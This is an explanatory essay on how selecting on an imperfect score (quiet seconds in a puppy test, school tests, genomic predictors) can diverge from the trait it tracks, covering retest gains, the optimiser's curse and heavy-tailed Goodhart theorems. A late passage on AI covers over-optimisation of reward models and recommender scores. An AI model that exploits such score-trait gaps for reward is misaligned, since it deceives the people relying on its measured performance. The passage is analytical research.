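People also score higher simply because they have taken a test before. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of computer-written test questions, gives average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations, or about six IQ points, when people repeat an identical test. The gain is 0.22 to 0.23 standard deviations with a different version, but it is often almost as large as with the identical test if the new questions differ only superficially. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, pooled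 122 studies of 153,185 people and found no further improvement after the third sitting. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, 203 people took a battery three times and improved by about ten IQ points with each new sitting.

Some of the improvement in scores on a retest could be real. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible causes: the ability itself may improve, influences unrelated to it may weaken, or people may learn tricks that work only on that kind of test. If nervousness fades after the first sitting, the second score may be a better measure than the first, even though the person is no more able.

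The pattern across tests suggests that *g* has little to do with score gains from retesting and training. *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 studies with 26,990 participants and found a correlation of −1.0 between a test's *g* loading and its gain, meaning that gains were smaller on tests with higher *g* loadings. The exact size of the correlation deserves some caution, because it is the most extreme value possible and was reached after statistical corrections. The conclusion is still plausible, since it would be surprising if a few hours of testing had made people more intelligent in general.

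Retesting helps remove luck from the scores, but it also gives candidates practice. If every candidate sits the test three times, average scores rise but the ranking may hardly change. If only some candidates have practised, a selector who ignores this will favour them.

### School tests with consequences

When schools are held accountable for their results, teachers have a reason to raise scores on a particular test. Researchers can check these gains with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared the pupils for. A dog breeder would need the same kind of held-out measure.

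In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) compared mathematics scores on two multiple-choice tests in a large, poor American school district. Scores were in grade equivalents, on which 3.7 was the national median for third-graders in spring. Until 1986 the district used a commercial test, called Test C in the study, and that year the median school scored 4.25. The district then switched to Test B, and the median fell to 3.7. By 1990 it had climbed back to 4.3. That year the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Against up-to-date norms, the median was 3.7, about six months of schooling below the result on Test B.

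The median school scored about 3.7 on an unfamiliar test in 1987 and again in 1990, while its official result rose by six months. Achievement therefore seems not to have improved, although the scales of the two tests are not strictly comparable. In reading, the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990, but its official score had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been false.

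The pupils might not have tried on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 other pupils a parallel form of Test B, with new questions of the same design. This test didn't count either, yet the scores were within a month of the official ones, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. They acknowledged, though, that practice from the official test could have hidden some lack of effort. The pupils hadn't changed much either, as the share from minority groups was almost constant on average.

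In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, the testing researcher Richard Phelps objects that the case for score inflation rests on little evidence, including this one study, which names neither the district nor the tests. Nobody outside the project can therefore check how well the tests' contents matched. The study's researchers had promised anonymity because districts feared the political consequences, and one district had withdrawn a few weeks before testing.

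*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the Texas state test, which pupils had to pass to graduate and which affected teachers' evaluations, with a national test that carried no consequences. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by .31 to .49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test they rose by .13 for white pupils and .15 for pupils of colour, and reading scores were rising in the rest of the country too. If pupils tried less hard on the national test because it had no consequences, that should have lowered their scores in both years and left the gain about the same.

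In mathematics, much more of the improvement was real. Texan fourth-graders gained .25 to .43 standard deviations on the national test between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than pupils nationwide. Gains on the state test from 1994 to 1998 were larger still. This suggests that pupils' mathematics skills did improve, but by less than their state scores implied. Pressure to raise a score can both improve the trait it is meant to track and inflate the score.

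### The top of the range

Selectors care most about the highest scorers, but these are often the people a test measures least accurately. Suppose that on a 40-question test, one candidate would average 39.2 correct answers and another 39.8. One careless slip can reverse their order. This is called a ceiling effect, and it happens because the test has too few hard questions to separate the candidates, so the remaining differences in their scores are mostly luck. Heron had the same problem with his bright rats. Practice and coaching make ceiling effects worse by pushing more people towards full marks.

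Mental tests also appear to reflect *g* less among people of higher ability, a pattern psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. In studies spanning a century, tests have generally correlated less with one another and loaded less on the general factor in groups of higher ability. If a test's loading falls from .7 in the whole population to .5 among the ablest, the share of its variation due to *g* falls from 49 to 25 per cent. A selector would then learn less about *g* from a gap in marks between two top scorers than from the same gap between two people in the whole population.

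When high scores correlate weakly, it is hard to tell whether the test has a ceiling or the abilities really are more separate at the top. A ceiling squeezes high scores together, which weakens their correlations even if the abilities are as closely related as ever. Looking only at high scorers has a similar effect. Harder questions will fix a ceiling, but if abilities really are more separate at the top, the selector needs a wider range of tests.

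### Questions to answer before the first round

The dog breeder could settle most of these in a few weeks, with the forty puppies she already has.

1. What is the target trait? She should write down what a calm dog does, in enough detail that someone else could judge it.
2. Do the puppies keep roughly the same order when she repeats the test? If not, she needs more sittings before she chooses.
3. Do the scores agree with a different kind of test, such as behaviour on a busy street? If they agree much less than two sittings of the barking test do, much of the score is specific to that test.
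4. What else produces a high score, and does it run in families? She can check the quietest puppies' hearing and leave out the deaf ones.
5. Have some puppies had more practice with strangers than others?
6. Can the test separate the best candidates? If several puppies never bark in 300 seconds, she needs a longer or harder test.
7. Which test of calmness will she keep out of the selection? She has to decide this now and test the first generation on it, or she will have nothing to compare later litters with.

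## One round of selection: how much of the gain is real

Once the breeder knows how closely quiet seconds track calmness, she can predict how much calmer her chosen puppies will be than the average of the forty. If score and trait both follow a bell curve, the prediction takes one multiplication. It can be badly wrong if a few puppies score very high for reasons other than calmness, and she can seldom tell from forty test results whether there are any such puppies.

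### Multiplying by the correlation

Measure score and trait in standard deviations from the group's average, and suppose that together they follow a normal distribution. Then:

expected gain in the trait = correlation × gain in the score

To see why, we can write each puppy's calmness as its score times the correlation, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score. In a joint normal distribution, uncorrelated quantities are independent, so the remainder averages zero among the quietest puppies, just as it does among the noisiest. The quietest puppies' average calmness is therefore their average score times the correlation. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) gives the same formula in raw units, where each extra unit of score raises the trait on average by the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score.

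Suppose the correlation between the score and the trait is 0.6. On average, the top scorer among ten candidates will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in the score, and therefore 0.92 above it in the trait.

| Number of candidates | Top scorer's lead in the score | Lead in the trait | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |
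| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 1.54 |

Going from ten candidates to a thousand roughly doubles both the shortfall and the gain in the trait. Under these assumptions, the breeder never does worse by testing more puppies, though each tenfold increase adds less to the gain than the one before.

The breeder's five quietest puppies averaged 244 quiet seconds, 64 more than the whole group. That is a selection intensity of 1.6, meaning they scored 1.6 standard deviations above the group average. With the shares assumed earlier, the correlation between score and calmness is .71, so the five are 1.13 standard deviations calmer than average. Of the 64 extra seconds, 32 come from calmness, 19 from other lasting features such as deafness, and 13 from luck. On a second test the five should therefore average about 231 seconds. The retest removes only the 13 seconds due to luck, so the breeder would still overestimate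 the puppies' calmness if she treated the 231 as a measure of calmness alone.

### The optimiser's curse

Anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three investments are all really worth zero, and an analyst's estimates of them are unbiased, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who believes it will be disappointed by that amount on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to Muehlhauser (2011) in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

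If the options' true values differ, the best option often gets the highest estimate and the disappointment shrinks. The original paper overstated how quickly it shrinks because its simulation contained an error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) revises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. In this case, the manager picks the best option 73 per cent of the time but still expects too much of it.

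As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the forecast is too optimistic because the forecaster has kept the estimates that look good. The curse does not make the choice itself wrong.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of the options, then choosing by the result. For normally distributed traits, this gives the same regression formula, with the group's average and spread as the prior knowledge. The breeder can estimate both from her forty puppies, but a manager with three unique investments has to guess them, so the correction is only as accurate as the guess. Statisticians have since developed corrected estimates and margins of error for options chosen because they looked best, as in *Inference on Winners*.

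If all the candidates took the same test, the correction lowers the high scores without changing the order. The order can change when some estimates are more accurate than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay illustrated this with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the reader's trial, those nine labels ranged from 36 to 60, so choosing the box with the highest label would yield 45 coins instead of 50.

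The same can happen with puppies. Suppose one puppy scores 80 seconds above average on a single test, and calmness accounts for half the variation in scores. Another is 60 seconds above average across four different tests, and calmness accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in that average. The leads expected to come from calmness are 40 and 48 seconds, so the breeder should prefer the second puppy, despite its lower score.

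### Garrabrant's circle

The formula assumes that candidates with extreme scores can also have extreme amounts of the trait. Garrabrant's example of extremal failure violates this assumption. In it, score and trait follow a joint normal distribution, except that no candidate can lie outside a large circle around the average.

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the circle's radius is five standard deviations. The circle rules out only about one candidate in ten thousand, so nobody would notice it in an ordinary sample. Candidates with a score of 3 average 1.8 in the trait, as the formula predicts. The average trait value peaks at about 2.1 when the score is a little under 4. It then drops to 1.7 at 4.5 and 0.7 at 4.9, because the circle allows a narrower range of trait values as the score rises. At a score of 5, the only possible trait value is the overall average.

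Someone who keeps sampling indefinitely will end up with the highest possible score and no gain in the trait, even though the correlation in the whole population is still 0.6. Picking the best of a few hundred will never reach the part of the circle where this matters.

### Heavy tails

In Garrabrant's example, no candidate has an enormous discrepancy between score and trait. If a few do, selection can fail even if there is no limit on what candidates can be.

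A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are not very rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than one in a hundred of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. In a power law, the share of values above *x* shrinks only as a fixed power of *x*, so in a typical one, 57 per cent of the values above four units are also above five.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) worked out the consequences in *When More Selection is Worse*, using a model of competing firms that applies equally well to puppies. Half of the candidates are able and have a trait of 1, while the rest have a trait of 0. A candidate's score is its trait plus its luck, and the luck never changes. To pass a threshold of 10, an able candidate needs luck above 9 and the others need luck above 10. The share of able candidates among those who pass therefore depends on how much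 more common luck above 9 is than luck above 10. The table gives this share for three standard distributions of luck.

| Distribution of luck | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Exponential | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy (very heavy tail) | 67% | 57% | 53% |

With normal luck, a value above 9 is about fifteen thousand times as common as one above 10, so nearly everyone who passes is able. With Cauchy luck, it is only 11 per cent more common, so those who pass are almost as evenly mixed as before selection. The exponential distribution is the borderline case, in which a stricter threshold does not change the proportion of able candidates among those who pass.

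Denrell and colleagues also simulated fifty firms, replacing the worst tenth in every period. When luck was very heavy-tailed, firms that had survived a hundred periods were less likely to be capable than firms that had survived twenty.

Thomas and Kwa explain the difference by where a very high score comes from. If trait and error are both normal, it usually comes from a fairly high trait together with a fairly large error, because an extreme value of either is rare. If both have heavy tails, it comes almost entirely from one of them. When the error's tail is heavy enough and sufficiently heavier than the trait's, it almost always comes from the error, and the average trait of the selected candidates returns to its level before selection. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives the exact conditions. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, harder selection keeps raising the trait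 as far as the trait can go.

### The theorems of El-Mhamdi and Hoang

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked how well score and trait correlate among the top scorers as the selector keeps a smaller fraction. Like Manheim and Garrabrant, they write the score as M = G + X, where G is the trait and X is the discrepancy. In all but one of their theorems, they assume that X is independent of G and has a finite variance.

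If G and X are both normal, the correlation between score and trait falls very slowly toward zero as selection gets stricter. It is 0.6 in the whole population, 0.29 in the top tenth, 0.23 in the top hundredth and 0.14 in the top millionth. The average trait among those selected keeps rising, and the correlation weakens only because their scores span a narrower range.

The result is worse if the trait has a maximum and the discrepancy follows a power law. As the threshold rises, the average trait among those who pass rises and then falls back to where it started, and the correlation between score and trait among them turns negative. Suppose the trait runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 3. A candidate with a trait of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 2 to pass, and one with a trait of 0 needs at least 3. Under a power law, candidates who need a larger discrepancy also exceed that minimum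 by more, on average, when they pass. With the power law used above, those with a trait of 1 exceed it by an average of 1.33 and score 4.33, while those with a trait of 0 exceed it by an average of 2 and score 5.

Even then, the group as a whole is no worse than an unselected one as long as the discrepancy is independent of the trait, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one. At worst, selecting too hard loses the whole gain, which leaves the group worse than moderate selection would but no worse than choosing at random.

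An almost perfect score gives little protection. In the case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted, the discrepancy's standard deviation was only 1/256 of the trait's, so score and trait correlated at more than .9999. The decline still began when the selector kept about one candidate in 256. They suggest a rule for the smallest fraction that it is safe to keep, where ρ is the correlation in the whole population:

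smallest safe fraction = √(1/ρ² − 1)

At a correlation of .99 this gives 14 per cent, and keeping the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of .99995.

The rule is too strict for general use. At a correlation of 0.6 it gives 133 per cent, which would forbid any selection, yet with normally distributed discrepancies, choosing the top scorer from a thousand candidates gains 1.94 standard deviations on the trait. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results also include milder cases. If the trait also follows a power law, and its tail is heavier than the discrepancy's, the score becomes an almost perfect guide at the top. In a plotted example where the discrepancy had the heavier tail, the trouble began only at about one candidate in four million. The rule is best read as a warning about one unfavourable combination, in which the trait has a maximum and the discrepancy has almost no limit.

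### Discrepancies that depend on the trait

Real tests often break the assumption that the error is independent of the trait. A puppy frozen with fear gets a high score for calmness because it is the opposite of calm. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post objected that scores usually fail in particular settings, and that random error is a poor description of such failures. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world where most faces are artificial.

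Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. Let *a* be the variance of the trait, *b* that of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance. If the two are jointly normal and *a* is larger than *b*, then at high thresholds the trait rises with each unit of score by:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is always positive, so dependence alone does not make selection backfire. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the outcome "benign" because the trait keeps rising even as its correlation with the score among the selected goes to zero. They add that a positive covariance slows the rise. For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a covariance of 0.3 lowers the gain per unit of score from .67 to .62. But it also spreads the scores out and raises the overall correlation between trait and score from .82 to .90. A breeder who keeps a fixed share of her puppies would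 therefore gain more with the covariance than without it.

Dependence between the trait and the discrepancy can be much more harmful when the discrepancy has a heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which candidates with little of the trait tend to have the largest discrepancies. Selection then drives the trait towards its minimum, well below the average of an unselected group. Surprisingly, the trait falls faster if the discrepancy's tail is lighter, because in this construction only candidates with almost none of the trait can then have a very large discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's one theorem that doesn't assume independence shows that the trait can fall without limit, even if the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the trait. These examples were built to show what can happen, and they aren't evidence of how often it does.

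Even when errors have light tails, stricter selection may stop producing real gains, as an example attached to Thomas and Kwa's post shows. Suppose a test measures very calm and very nervous dogs perfectly, but makes large, normally distributed errors for ordinary dogs, those within one standard deviation of the average. An ordinary dog with a lucky error is far more common than a dog that is really four standard deviations calmer than average. Almost all of the highest scorers are therefore ordinary dogs, and their average calmness can't be much more than one standard deviation above the mean, however strictly the breeder selects. If the test were equally inaccurate for every dog, the gain would have no such limit. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) makes the related point that the highest-performing people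 may not be the ablest if extreme results mostly indicate that luck played a large part.

### Which case a real test resembles

A score that adds up many small, separate influences tends towards a normal distribution. Examples include Tryon's maze score, which counted wrong turns over 19 runs, most examinations, and the polygenic scores that some parents use to choose embryos. Many of these scores also have a maximum. On a 40-question test, luck can't add more than 40 marks. If candidates take such a test honestly, very strict selection will at worst stop producing further gains once everyone selected has the maximum score.

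A maximum score is weaker evidence of calmness if a few puppies can reach it for another reason. Suppose one puppy in a thousand is deaf and stays quiet for the full 300 seconds. If one in a hundred of the hearing puppies also does, about 9 per cent of the perfect scores belong to deaf puppies. If the breeder makes the test so hard that only one hearing puppy in ten thousand gets a perfect score, the figure is 91 per cent. A harder test separates the calmest puppies better, but fewer of them get perfect scores, so deaf puppies make up a larger share of those who do.

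The heavy-tailed results apply to scores that have no practical maximum and that one influence can dominate. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a program recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the program shows them. The test used to choose the program underestimated how strongly the tastes would shift. Across 100,000 candidate programs, the test score and the user's real satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The program with the highest test score, 61,099, had a real satisfaction score of 986, while another candidate had one of 56,539. The simulation is a toy, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge, but the discrepancy came from one ordinary mistaken assumption. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found light-tailed scores in reward models used to train language models, but thought the errors were probably not independent of quality.

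Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance which case they are in, because nobody can write down the full goal as a formula and so calculate how the discrepancy is distributed. They consider the harmful case a plausible default and want developers to stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin. Their argument for uncertainty is stronger than their argument for that default, because being unable to calculate a tail is no evidence that it is heavy. A dog breeder can't write down a formula for calmness either, but she is better placed because she can live with a few of the dogs and see how calm they are.

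### How hard to select when the tail is unknown

Suppose one candidate in a thousand has a trick that adds ten standard deviations to its score and nothing to its trait. For everyone else, score and trait correlate at 0.60 as before. The trick lowers the correlation across the whole population only from 0.60 to 0.57, and most samples of forty candidates will not include anyone who has it. Its effect on the selected candidates can be much larger.

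| Choice | Gain in the trait without the trick | Gain with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Top scorer of 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Top scorer of 100 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| Top scorer of 1,000 | 1.94 | 0.82 |
| All of the top ten of 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.45 |

Suppose a selector needs one candidate and can take the top scorer from a group of a hundred or a group of a thousand. The larger group adds 0.44 if there is no trick and subtracts 0.54 if there is, so it is the better choice unless the trick is at least 45 per cent likely to exist. If the candidates with the trick are also three standard deviations below average in the trait, as terrified puppies might be in calmness, the break-even probability drops to about 17 per cent. The choice therefore depends on how much damage a rare trick would do as well as on how likely it is to exist.

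Keeping the top ten of a thousand is a good compromise. Compared with keeping only the top scorer, it gives up about 0.35 if there is no trick and gains more than 0.6 if there is, because on average only one of the ten has the trick. Breeders do something like this anyway, since they need several parents. A selector who needs only one candidate can get the same expected gain by drawing one of the ten at random.

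In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theorem called "Goldilocks' law" supports moderate selection in a more general setting. However little information about the true goal goes into making a score, there is some score for which limited optimisation improves on the starting point but a sufficiently capable optimiser causes a catastrophe. The theorem does not identify the best amount of optimisation for a given score, but the breeder can look for it by giving another test of calmness to a few puppies from each band of scores. If the puppies in the top band are no calmer than those in the band below, she is selecting beyond the useful range.

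She can also improve the score instead of testing more puppies. If the errors are normally distributed, it is best to use forty tests on forty different puppies. With a correlation of .71, the quietest will be 1.53 standard deviations calmer than average, compared with 1.38 for the best of ten puppies that each take four different tests. If rare tricks are a concern, several different tests are safer, particularly if a puppy has to do reasonably well on every test. Denrell and colleagues proved that repeated selection keeps raising the share of able candidates, even with very heavy-tailed luck, as long as the luck is new each time.

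In their model with Cauchy luck, about 1.6 per cent of all candidates pass all five tests when each has a threshold of 1, and 97 per cent of those who pass are able. If a single test is made strict enough to pass the same proportion, only 51 per cent of those who pass are able. The five tests have to be different, not the barking test repeated five times.

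## Many rounds: how the score and the trait come apart

The quietest puppies are calmer than average. Since the breeder is going to breed from them, she also needs to know how much of that calmness their offspring will inherit, and whether later rounds of selection will improve the dogs as much as the first.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of a round with the breeder's equation:

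change in the next generation's average = heritability × the selected parents' lead

The lead is the gap between the parents' average score and the average for the whole group they came from. If the chosen puppies stay quiet for 64 seconds longer than average and the heritability of the score is 0.5, their offspring should average 32 seconds more than the previous litters. The equation assumes that the breeder selects fathers and mothers equally strictly and raises each generation in the same way.

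To find out how much of the change is calmness, we can split the score into three parts:

score = T + B + noise

T, the target, is the inherited part of calmness. B is everything else puppies inherit that keeps them quiet, such as some forms of deafness. The noise is whatever they don't pass on, including the effects of upbringing and a meal before the test. Suppose genes account for 30 of the 50 percentage points of variation that come from calmness, and for 20 of the 30 that come from other lasting features. If the score's variance is set to 1, the variances of T, B and the noise are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

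If the breeder keeps the quietest fifth of the puppies, the selection intensity is 1.4. Each inherited part of the score rises by 1.4 times its variance, so T rises by 0.42 and B by 0.28, in standard deviations of the score. The score rises by 0.70, and 60 per cent of that rise is a real change in the trait.

If the variances stayed the same, ten rounds would raise the score by 7.0 and T by 4.2. The average puppy would be quiet for the full 300 seconds by the fifth round, so the breeder would have to lengthen the test. The gap between score and trait would widen by 0.28 in every round, but T would never fall, however long she continued.

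### When the trait falls

The result changes if puppies tend to inherit T and B together, or tend to inherit one without the other. Let C be the covariance of T and B, which is negative if puppies with more of one usually have less of the other. Then:

change in T = selection intensity × (variance of T + C) / standard deviation of the score

The change in B follows the same formula, with B's variance in place of T's. T falls only if C is negative and larger in size than T's variance. A covariance can't be larger in size than the square root of the product of the two variances, so T can fall only if B varies more than T does. In the kennel above, T varies more, so selection can't lower T whatever the covariance is.

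In a different kennel, some genetic variants make puppies less calm but keep them quiet, because the puppies freeze in front of strangers. T has a variance of 0.1, B has a variance of 0.4, and C is −0.15. Upbringing adds 0.3 to the score's variance by making some puppies calmer and therefore quieter, and luck adds 0.5, so the score's variance is again 1. When the breeder keeps the quietest fifth, B rises by 0.35 in the next generation and T falls by 0.07, so the score rises by 0.28.

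She would see no sign of the problem in the living puppies. Their scores correlate with their calmness at .40, because well-raised puppies are both calmer and quieter, and the ones she picks are calmer than the rest. But they are calmer because of their upbringing, which they don't pass on. The score was already a bad guide to genetic differences in calmness before she started, and testing more puppies in the same way would only confirm the positive correlation. To discover the problem, she would have to breed a generation and measure its calmness, or check whether the relatives of quiet puppies are calm when someone else has raised them.

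Selection also changes the variances and the covariance, so a breeder who starts in the first kennel will not necessarily stay there.

### The Bulmer effect

The first change comes after a single round, when T and B become negatively related among the selected parents even if they were unrelated before. A puppy can get into the quietest fifth through a high T, a high B or good luck, so one that passes with a low T probably has a high B to make up for it. The parents also resemble each other more than the whole group did, so the variances of T and B both shrink. Geneticists call this loss of variance the Bulmer effect, after M. G. Bulmer, who described it in 1971.

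In the first kennel, the variance of T among the selected parents is 0.23 instead of 0.30, and the covariance is −0.05 instead of zero. Mating then reshuffles the genes and undoes about half of the change, but the next round of selection renews it. If a very large number of genes affect the score and none of them loses its variation, T's gain per round falls from 0.42 to 0.36 and then settles at about 0.34. B's gain shrinks in the same proportion, so calmness still makes up 60 per cent of the improvement. The covariance settles at −0.03, while T's variance is still 0.25. On its own, the Bulmer effect reduces the breeder's progress by about a fifth and comes nowhere near causing a reversal.

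The effect is larger when selection is more accurate. Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021) found this in *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling*, which simulates a crop breeder who wants to improve two traits. The traits start with a genetic correlation of −0.5, so plants with good genes for one tend to have poor genes for the other. In each of twenty cycles, the breeder grows 5,000 plants and keeps 50 as parents. With index selection, the breeder adds up each plant's two predicted values and keeps the plants with the highest totals. With independent culling, the breeder first discards plants that fall short on one trait, then picks the remaining plants that are best on the other.

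With almost perfect predictions, index selection made the correlation 64 per cent more unfavourable, from −0.5 to about −0.8, and independent culling made it 29 per cent more unfavourable. With poor predictions, which had a correlation of 0.3 with the true values, the increases were 17 per cent for index selection and 9 per cent for independent culling. Index selection strengthens the negative correlation more than culling does because it keeps plants that are outstanding in one trait and mediocre in the other.

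Both traits still improved. They varied about equally, so one could fall only if the correlation went below −1, which is impossible. Index selection gained at most 4 per cent more than culling. Culling came that close only when the simulation calculated the best cut-off for each trait in every cycle. When it instead kept a fixed tenth of the plants on each trait, and one trait was worth five times as much as the other, index selection was 310 per cent more efficient at turning genetic diversity into gain.

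The comparison is less simple for the dog breeder, because quiet seconds are already an index. They combine calmness, deafness and fear, with weights she didn't choose. She could cull on deafness separately if she tested for it, but she can't set a cut-off for a cause of quietness she hasn't thought of.

When an unfavourable correlation survives many cycles, selection may have created part of it, and that part should fade if plant breeders stop selecting for a few generations. Batista and colleagues point out that breeders usually conclude that the same genes affect both traits.

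### Variants that run out

Geneticists call a variant fixed once every dog in the kennel carries it. A fixed variant can't make one dog calmer than another, so selection on it produces no further gain. If all the variants behind T become fixed while some of those behind B still vary, the trait stops improving but the score keeps rising.

Fixation can also make the trait fall, not just lag behind the score. Suppose T and B start with the variances of the first kennel, 0.3 and 0.2, but a few of the variants cause fear. Each of these makes a puppy one unit less calm and adds two units of quietness through freezing, so it raises the score by one. Together they contribute 0.02 to the variance of T, 0.08 to that of B, and −0.04 to the covariance. In the first round T rises by 0.38, and the breeder has no reason to worry. If the variants that affect only calmness later become fixed, selection can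 change T only through the fear variants. T then falls by about 0.04 a round, while the score still rises by about 0.25. These figures are invented, and the fear variants would eventually become fixed too, but the example shows that selecting on a score can improve the trait at first and worsen it later.

A breeder who keeps few parents will also lose some good variants through drift. In *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022) simulated fifty generations of livestock, keeping a fifth of the animals each time. They compared selection on an animal's own measured trait with genomic selection, which uses a polygenic score. The simulated breeder recalculated the score every generation from recent records.

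More than 20 per cent of the genetic variance disappeared in the first three generations, mostly through the Bulmer effect. Later losses came from variants becoming fixed or disappearing. After fifty generations of genomic selection, less than 20 per cent of the variance remained if gene effects simply added up, compared with about 40 per cent after selection on the animals' own measurements. Genomic selection improved the animals faster at first. By the end, selection on own measurements had overtaken it in the simulations where genes interacted, and in every simulation if the polygenic score left out the candidate's own record.

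According to a companion paper, also called *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, genomic selection fixed five times as many unfavourable variants as selection on the animals' own measurements did. Many of these variants lay close to a favourable one on the same chromosome, so animals that inherited one usually inherited the other.

Jannink (2010), in *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, compared genomic selection with ordinary field selection in simulations based on the DNA of 192 barley lines. Genomic selection gained more at first because each cycle took one season instead of two. It reached a plateau after about twelve cycles, whether or not the trait was highly heritable and whether the breeder had started with records from 200 plants or 1,000. By then, inbreeding had used up most of the genetic variance. Field selection was still making progress when the simulation ended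 after twenty seasons.

Jannink then gave extra weight to favourable variants that were still rare, so that fewer would be lost. This raised the final gain by 22 per cent on average and reduced the gain in early cycles only slightly. The result supports the view that lost variants had caused much of the stall. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. In *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values*, a simulation of fifty generations, similar weights added only 1.6 per cent and took 25 generations to make up for the early losses.

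A stall doesn't always mean that variation has run out, since Tryon's lines stopped diverging while they still varied.

### Predictors that nobody retrains

Genomic selection is fast because a breeder can score a seedling from its DNA and breed from it without waiting to see how it grows. She first measures the trait in a training population and estimates how much each of several thousand genetic markers, places in the DNA where individuals differ, should add to the score. A marker usually doesn't affect the trait itself, but it may lie close to a variant that does. She can then use the same estimates for many rounds of selection.

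The luck in such a score comes from the predictor's estimates, not from the reading, since a plant's DNA is the same every time she reads it. Some markers looked good in the training population by chance. The offspring inherit those markers, and the same error raises their scores, so the noise from training becomes part of B.

For selection on a prediction, the breeder's equation takes this form:

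gain in the trait = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation

Accuracy is the correlation between the predicted and the true genetic values of the candidates. A reversal requires it to be negative.

Part of a predictor's accuracy comes from family relationships. Habier, Fernando and Dekkers (2007), in *The Impact of Genetic Relationship Information on Genome-Assisted Breeding Values*, showed that markers capture how closely animals are related. If one bull in the training population had excellent daughters, any marker he carried will look useful. Solberg, Sonesson and colleagues (2009), in *Persistence of accuracy of genome-wide breeding values over generations*, likewise warn that marker effects may stand in for pedigree. This family information fades quickly because an ancestor's genetic contribution halves with each generation. The rest of the accuracy comes from markers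 near causal variants and lasts longer. In the real data analysed in *Predicting the accuracy of genomic predictions*, 70 per cent of the family part and 97 per cent of the rest carried over from each generation to the next, leaving 17 per cent and 85 per cent after five generations.

The marker part shrinks because of recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes when an animal forms eggs or sperm. If recombination separates a marker from its causal variant in one case out of a hundred, 74 per cent of their association survives thirty generations, but only 4 per cent survives if it separates them in one case out of ten. Including the causal variants in the predictor only partly solves this problem. In the simulation reported in *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction*, including variants responsible for 80 per cent of the genetic variance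 slowed the loss of accuracy with only one of the four prediction methods.

Accuracy falls even faster when breeders select on the predictor. *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* (Wolc, Arango and colleagues, 2011) cites a simulation by Muir (2007) in which accuracy declined much more rapidly under such selection than under random mating. Selection uses up only the genetic differences that the predictor captures. Suppose the accuracy is 0.7, which means the predictor captures 49 per cent of the genetic variance. If selection removes nine tenths of that variance and none of the rest, the accuracy drops to 0.3, even if every estimated effect is still correct.

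Müller, Schopp and Melchinger (2017), in *Persistency of Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain in Synthetic Populations*, simulated thirty cycles of maize breeding with a predictor trained only once, keeping ten plants out of a hundred each cycle. Accuracy started between 0.7 and 0.8, dropped sharply after the first selection and ended near 0.1. The trait rose quickly and then levelled off. A cycle at an accuracy of 0.1 gains less than a seventh as much as one at 0.75, even without counting the loss of genetic variance. With a predictor based on pedigree alone, progress virtually stopped after two cycles.

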